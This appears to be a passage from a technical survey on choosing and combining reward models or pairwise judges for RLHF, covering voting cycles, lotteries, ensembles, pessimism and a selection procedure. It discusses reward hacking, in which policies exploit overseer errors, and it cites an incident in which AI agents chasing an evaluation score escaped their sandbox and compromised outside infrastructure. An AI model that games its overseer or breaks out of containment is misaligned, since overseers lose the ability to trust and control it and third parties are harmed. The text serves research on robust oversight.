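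On AlpacaEval, the adversarial rival adds 4.2 points, but judging separate items adds almost nothing over giving a single overall verdict. Correcting for style reduces PROSPER's lead over RLCF on Arena-Hard to 2.2 points, so part of the original lead came from how the responses look. PROSPER averaged 71.7 on five tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning, slightly below the starting model's 72.6. Most of the loss came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

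## Choosing an overseer when no candidate beats all the others

With Nash learning or PROSPER, the developer doesn't have to pick a scalar reward model, but somebody still has to pick the judge. Suppose the three reward models from the running example are the only candidates and their cycle is real, with A beating B 60% of the time, B beating C 55% and C beating A 70%. The developer has at least six options.

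| Option | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top of a ranking | With Borda, the highest average win rate against the pool (57.5%, for C) | The pool resembles the rivals that matter |
| Draw from a maximal lottery | A win rate of at least 50%, on average, against any candidate | Rivals cannot see the result of the draw |
| Maximise the worst case over user groups | The best possible win rate for the group that fares worst | The margins within each group are reliable |
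| Average the scores | Smaller errors | The scores share a scale and the models make different mistakes |
| Send each context to its own overseer | The best overseer for each context | Every context has enough data to identify it |
| Keep a pairwise judge | A policy that the judge prefers to any rival at least half the time | The judge is right even about unfamiliar responses |

### Rankings, user groups and routing

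A ranking depends on which other models are in the pool. In an earlier example, adding two copies of B put A first. A developer can avoid this by choosing the candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Here that is C, which wins at least 45% of its comparisons with each rival, and adding copies doesn't change any model's worst defeat. But this rule can pick a model that loses to every other one. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each winner takes 80% of the comparisons, and a fourth model wins 45% against each of the three. The rule picks the fourth model, because A, B and C each win only 20% against one rival. A maximal lottery would give the fourth model no weight.

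Robust lotteries protect groups of users whose preferences a pooled result can hide. Khalaf and colleagues prove that if one candidate beats or ties every other in every group, choosing it outright is optimal. They also prove that widening the range of populations to protect can never raise the guarantee. Small samples can skew the lottery. Suppose B beats A 90% of the time in a large group, while A has won all three comparisons in a small one. With full protection for both groups, the robust lottery gives A 56% of the weight. Yet if the small group liked the two models equally, A would still win all three comparisons one time in eight.

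Routing works well when the candidates have different strengths and the developer can tell which one suits a prompt. In the invented example of coding, medicine and poetry, sending each subject to its best reward model gives 90% accuracy instead of 80%. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* describes a way to learn a router from recorded votes. The method assumes that every pair of candidates has some chance of being compared in every context, and that within a context, the choice of pairs does not depend on how the comparison would turn out. The votes bias the router if, for example, staff mostly request comparisons in which they expect an upset.

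Routing by prompt cannot help when people disagree about a single prompt, as Ann, Ben and Cleo did. Routing by user would give each of them their favourite response. That may suit a request for a poem, but not a question about medication dosage.

### Drawing an overseer once per run or once per prompt

The maximal lottery in the running example gives A, B and C weights of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. A developer might draw one reward model with these probabilities and use it for a whole training run, which produces a lottery over policies. The 50% guarantee applies to those policies only if the margins came from comparing trained policies, because margins between responses chosen by best-of-N selection may change after training.

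Even then, the guarantee applies only before the draw. Afterwards the developer has a single policy, and a rival who knows which one can choose the policy that beats it. The developer's policy then wins 30% of the time if the draw picked A, 40% if it picked B and 45% if it picked C, for an average of 40% over the draw. Choosing C without a draw guarantees 45% against the same rival, so a developer whose competitors can study its policy before responding does better, by this measure, without the lottery.

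Drawing a new reward model for each prompt has a quite different effect. The expected reward for a response y is

p(A) × r_A(y) + p(B) × r_B(y) + p(C) × r_C(y),

which is the weighted average of the three scores. In ordinary policy-gradient training the reward enters linearly, so the average update is the same as if the developer had trained on this weighted score from the start. The draw only adds noise. If the algorithm first rescales each prompt's rewards to a standard spread, the policy trains on the average of the rescaled scores instead.

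A policy trained on an average can learn a response that none of the reward models would choose. Suppose A, B and C would select X, Y and Z, and that each finds a fourth response, W, acceptable:

| Response | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| W | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

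With a weak KL penalty, the policy learns to produce W. The margin matrix contains no comparison with W, so the 50% guarantee does not cover it. W may be a good compromise, but if people prefer each of the other responses to it 80% of the time, the policy wins only 20% of comparisons with them. The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. Doubling all of B's scores does not change how it ranks the responses, but it raises the average score to 1.14 for Y and 0.94 for W, so the policy would learn to produce Y instead.

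The KL penalty makes the difference between the two kinds of draw easy to calculate. As in the previous section, the best policy under the penalty depends on e^(reward/λ). Averaging the rewards therefore gives a weighted geometric mean of the policies that the reward models would produce separately, whereas drawing one reward model per run gives the ordinary weighted mean. Suppose one reward model's policy produces X 90% of the time, Y 1% and W 9%, and another's produces X 1%, Y 90% and W 9%. An even draw between the two policies produces W 9% of the time, while training on the average reward raises that to 32%.

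Best-of-N selection preserves the 50% guarantee because picking the top response is not a linear operation. If the developer draws a reward model for each prompt and returns the response it scores highest, the output is always X, Y or Z, in the lottery's proportions. The guarantee holds on the kind of prompts that produced the margins, as long as rivals cannot predict the draw.

### The overseer moves first

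A maximal lottery protects against a rival that picks another reward model from the pool, but a training run has no such rival. The overseer's opponent is the policy, which adapts after the developer has fixed the overseer. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes RLHF as a game of this kind, in which the designer leads by choosing the reward model and the KL penalty, and the policy optimiser follows. Reward hacking occurs when the optimiser exploits a mistake in the designer's commitment, and the KL penalty limits how much it can do so.

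A reward model can be unbeaten in its pool and still be dangerous to optimise against. For example, reward model C might make fewer mistakes than B on a test of a thousand ordinary responses, but give a huge score to any response that contains a certain phrase. If the phrase never appears in the test, C beats B, but a policy trained on C may learn to repeat the phrase. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which takes a statistical view of the method, also distinguishes fitting preference data well from being a good target for optimisation.

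The danger grows with the amount of searching. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study best-of-N selection when the overseer's errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If v measures the variance of those errors, the overseer overrates the selected response by at most

√(2v × ln N)

on average, apart from any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. With v = 1, the bound is 2.4 points for 16 responses and 4.3 for 10,000. Training is harder to bound, because the policy can learn where the errors are instead of finding them by luck.

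The consequences can go well beyond bad text. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, pursuing a high score on an internal evaluation, escaped their isolated test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

A leader who anticipates the follower's response may do best with a reward model that misstates people's preferences. Wang and colleagues prove this for rewards that must lie between 0 and a fixed cap. The best reward model gives the cap to every response whose true value is above a threshold, and 0 to every response below it. The threshold is the average true value of the trained policy's responses. In the earlier example of slanted and neutral responses, this rule produces the exaggerated rewards if the cap is 3. The policy's responses are then worth 1.69 to the user on average.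 A reward model that gave the exact values would yield only 1.23, even though it would win any comparison based on closeness to the user's ratings. The theorem assumes that the leader knows the true values. If the leader overrates a bad response enough to put it above the threshold, that response also gets the cap.

The order of moves changes if the developer keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats the policy as the leader, because its responses determine what the reward model learns next. Standard training ignores this influence. The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting responses can reinforce the errors, which the paper calls alignment collapse. In small-scale experiments, collapse was especially likely when the reward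 model was too simple to represent people's true preferences. A penalty on the policy's influence over later reward models prevented it, including in a test with Llama 3.2 1B. A developer's margin matrix for a pool of overseers therefore goes out of date whenever one of them is retrained.

### Averaging and its limits

Averaging several reward models makes it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any one of them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) traces the main methods for combining reward models to Coste and colleagues (2023), who used the mean of the scores, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The last two methods are pessimistic, meaning that they lower the reward when the models disagree, and both reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions soon afterwards, but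 found that a policy can still exploit mistakes that all the models share. Their ensembles worked better when the models already differed before reward-model training than when they differed only in that training.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much shared mistakes matter. If J reward models have errors of equal variance, with an average correlation of ρ between them, averaging is only as good as using

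J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. In one of their tests, four real reward models were worth about 1.5.

Disagreement between the models does not reveal the errors they share. If every model gives a long answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every model may have added three points for length. The scores are the same either way, so detecting the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble. That evidence is hard to get for open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab tried two further reward models as outside checks, and the correlation between the two was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

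One test compared ways of combining five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The best single model chose a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, the mean of the five scores did so for 10.0%, and the minimum for 10.8%. A perfect selector would have reached only 37%, because the small language model that wrote the answers often produced no correct one. The differences between these methods were within sampling error, so the test gives no reason to prefer a complicated rule to the mean.

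Hahami and colleagues show that all three of Coste's methods approximate one formula. They replace the ensemble's scores r with

−λ × ln(average of e^(−r/λ)),

where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The formula gives the worst average score that an adversary could produce by shifting weight towards the lower scores, if larger shifts cost more. A large λ makes shifts expensive, so the result is close to the mean. A small λ brings it close to the minimum. If four reward models give a response 2, 2, 2 and −2, the mean is 1, and the results are:

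| λ | Full formula | Mean minus variance / 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.86 | −19.00 |

The variance method matches the full formula exactly when the possible scores follow a normal distribution. When one model strongly disagrees with the rest, the method can give a score far below even the harshest model's. The variance is also hard to estimate with few models. With five, the typical error is about 71%. Using the same λ for the adversary and the KL penalty is a convenience, and Hahami and colleagues say the two need not be equal.

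Disagreement may still help a developer decide which comparisons to send to people. Formenti and colleagues train one policy to write a response and another to write an alternative that makes an ensemble disagree about which is better. On new prompts, the trained policies produced more comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed strongly and preferred the opposite response to the one a synthetic oracle preferred. However, the experiments were small, and Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

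### Pessimism with and without a scalar reward

Several newer methods build pessimism into a single reward model or into the selection of responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give cautious scores, and reports that developers can then train a policy on it without a KL penalty. The resulting policy was good despite moving far from its starting point, which suggests that the penalty can rule out good policies along with bad ones. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains the policy directly on preference data, using the lowest of several reward estimates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N selection. It proves an improvement over ordinary selection, but in a setting that it describes as too simple to model language realistically.

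Pessimism is harder to apply when the developer keeps a pairwise judge. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, explain why with three responses, X, Y and Z. The data show that X always beats Y, but contain no comparisons with Z. A cautious developer looks for the policy with the best guaranteed win rate, whatever the rival plays and whatever the unknown preferences are. Always playing X guarantees nothing, because the rival can play Z, and Z might always beat X. If the policy plays Z with probability q and X otherwise, its worst-case win rate is q/2 against Z and (1 − q)/2 against X. The best choice is q = 1/2, which guarantees a win rate of 25%.

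Half the time, therefore, the cautious policy produces the response about which nothing is known. If X always beats Z, a policy that always plays X beats the cautious one 75% of the time. A pessimistic reward model does not have this problem, because it gives unfamiliar responses low scores, so the policy avoids them.

Gupta and colleagues solve the problem by limiting the rival to responses that the data cover well. The policy then plays X. They prove that it wins at least

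1/2 − 2√(Cε)

of comparisons with any policy that the data cover. Here ε measures how much the preference functions that fit the data still disagree on responses like those in the data, and C measures how far the rival may stray from them. With C = 1, the guarantee is 48% when ε is 0.0001 but only 30% when ε is 0.01. It says nothing about rivals that use unfamiliar responses.

The practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy against a preference model that keeps changing to the policy's disadvantage while staying close to the data. A second version, PRPO, uses scalar rewards. In a summarisation task, Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred P3O's summaries to those of three standard methods 63% to 66% of the time, and to PRPO's 53% of the time. In a helpful-assistant task, a standard form of Nash learning beat P3O 67% of the time, but its responses were 40% to 50% longer. P3O and PRPO did much better against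 it when the researchers asked the judge to value concision as well.

These tables also provide a test for cycles among trained policies. The same judge compared all ten pairs of five policies on each task, and on both tasks all ten results fit a single ranking. If coin flips had decided every pair, each table would have contained 2.5 cyclic triples on average. The five policies came from different training methods, not from a pool of competing reward models, so the result is only indirect evidence about such a pool.

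*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) also presents an algorithm for finding a policy that does well when the judge's preferences may be wrong. The basic version uses a table of preferences between every pair of m responses, so each step takes time proportional to m², which is manageable for a short list but not for everything a language model could write.

### Candidates that judge one another

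A developer without enough human labels may ask the candidates to evaluate each other. The Language Model Council, which Qian and colleagues describe, takes this furthest by having language models write the prompts, answer them and vote on one another's answers. The result of such a vote reflects the voters' biases. Afrin and Shihab cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models recognise and favour their own responses.

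If three candidates vote on every pair and always vote for themselves, the votes of the two being compared cancel and the third candidate decides. But suppose the pool contains A, C and three copies of B. The copies cast three of the five votes in every comparison, so B beats both A and C, however good those models are. A maximal lottery then gives B all the weight, because the method is immune to copies among the candidates but not among the voters.

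Reward models that rank responses very differently can still share biases. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies (at least 128,000 each) as an answer to a question about "the greatest thing ever". The rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer, so one reward model is not a safe substitute for another. But the models also tended to overvalue common tokens and undervalue references to certain identity groups. A vote among them would show where they disagree, but it would not correct the biases they share.

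Economists have also studied whether a voting rule would choose itself. In the running example, the Borda count picks C and Baldwin's method picks B. If people care only about which reward model wins, a majority prefers Baldwin's method to Borda, because B beats C. Baldwin's method would lose to any rule that picks A, and that rule would lose to Borda, so majority preferences among the rules form the same cycle as those among the reward models.

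Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorems*, shows that the difficulty is general. A rule is self-selective if it chooses itself from any set of rival rules when people rank the rules by their outcomes. Koray proves that dictatorships are the only self-selective rules among those that always return one winner, treat all alternatives alike and respect unanimous preferences. A single reward model is trivially self-selective, because the response it would pick is always the one it scores highest. A, B and C would therefore each choose themselves, so self-selectivity is no evidence that a reward model is good.

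Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study votes on whether to replace a status quo, where the rule sets the number of votes needed for change. They call a rule self-stable if voters using it would not replace it with another threshold. Suppose a panel of five can replace the current overseer by three votes, and three members would rather require four. The panel votes to raise the threshold, so the three-vote rule is not self-stable. The four-vote rule then stays in place, because only two members want to go back. Which rules are stable therefore depends on the panel's members, and this also applies to a panel of reward models. Somebody outside the pool has to choose the rule, preferably before seeing the results.

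### A procedure for choosing

1. Fix the target and the oracle. Coyne recommends annotators who reproduce the designers' judgments if the target is what the designers want, experts if it is a matter of fact, and a representative sample if the population has the right to decide. The instructions should match. Asking which response best fits company policy invites annotators to apply the designers' standards, whereas asking whether the system should be able to produce a response puts the decision to them. The weights for different domains also belong in this step, before anyone knows which candidate they favour.

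2. Test every candidate on the same items with the same oracle. A cycle in the pooled right-or-wrong verdicts then means that some are missing or the calculation is wrong.

3. Publish the full margin matrix, with the number of comparisons and ties for each pair and separate matrices for domains and groups of users. Readers can calculate most rankings from the matrix, but they cannot recover the matrix from a ranking.

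4. Test any cycle against noise. The developer can resample the prompts many times, keeping all the verdicts on a prompt together, and count how often the cycle returns. B's 55% win rate against C is one standard error above an even split with 100 independent comparisons, two with 400 and four with 1,600. If the cycle often disappears, the candidates are too close to separate with the available data.

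5. Remove clones from both the candidates and the judges. Models that make the same mistakes on the same items count as near-clones even if they have different names. In doubtful cases, the developer can repeat the analysis with only one of the models.

6. Choose the rule according to how the overseer will be used. A candidate that beats all the others is the natural choice. If there is a real cycle and only one training run, the candidate with the mildest heaviest defeat is reasonable, provided it does not lose to everyone. A lottery suits best-of-N selection, where the developer can make a fresh draw for each prompt. Robust lotteries are useful when large groups of users disagree, and routing when the candidates are good at different subjects. If the candidates are nearly tied, resistance to over-optimisation and reward variance on the actual starting policy are better reasons for a choice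 than a small difference in rank.

7. Test the chosen overseer in a short training run before relying on it. The oracle should grade fresh responses at regular intervals, including some chosen at random and some on which other reward models disagree. If the overseer's scores keep rising while the oracle's grades fall, the policy is exploiting the overseer, and the developer should stop the run and reconsider the choice, whatever the margin matrix showed.
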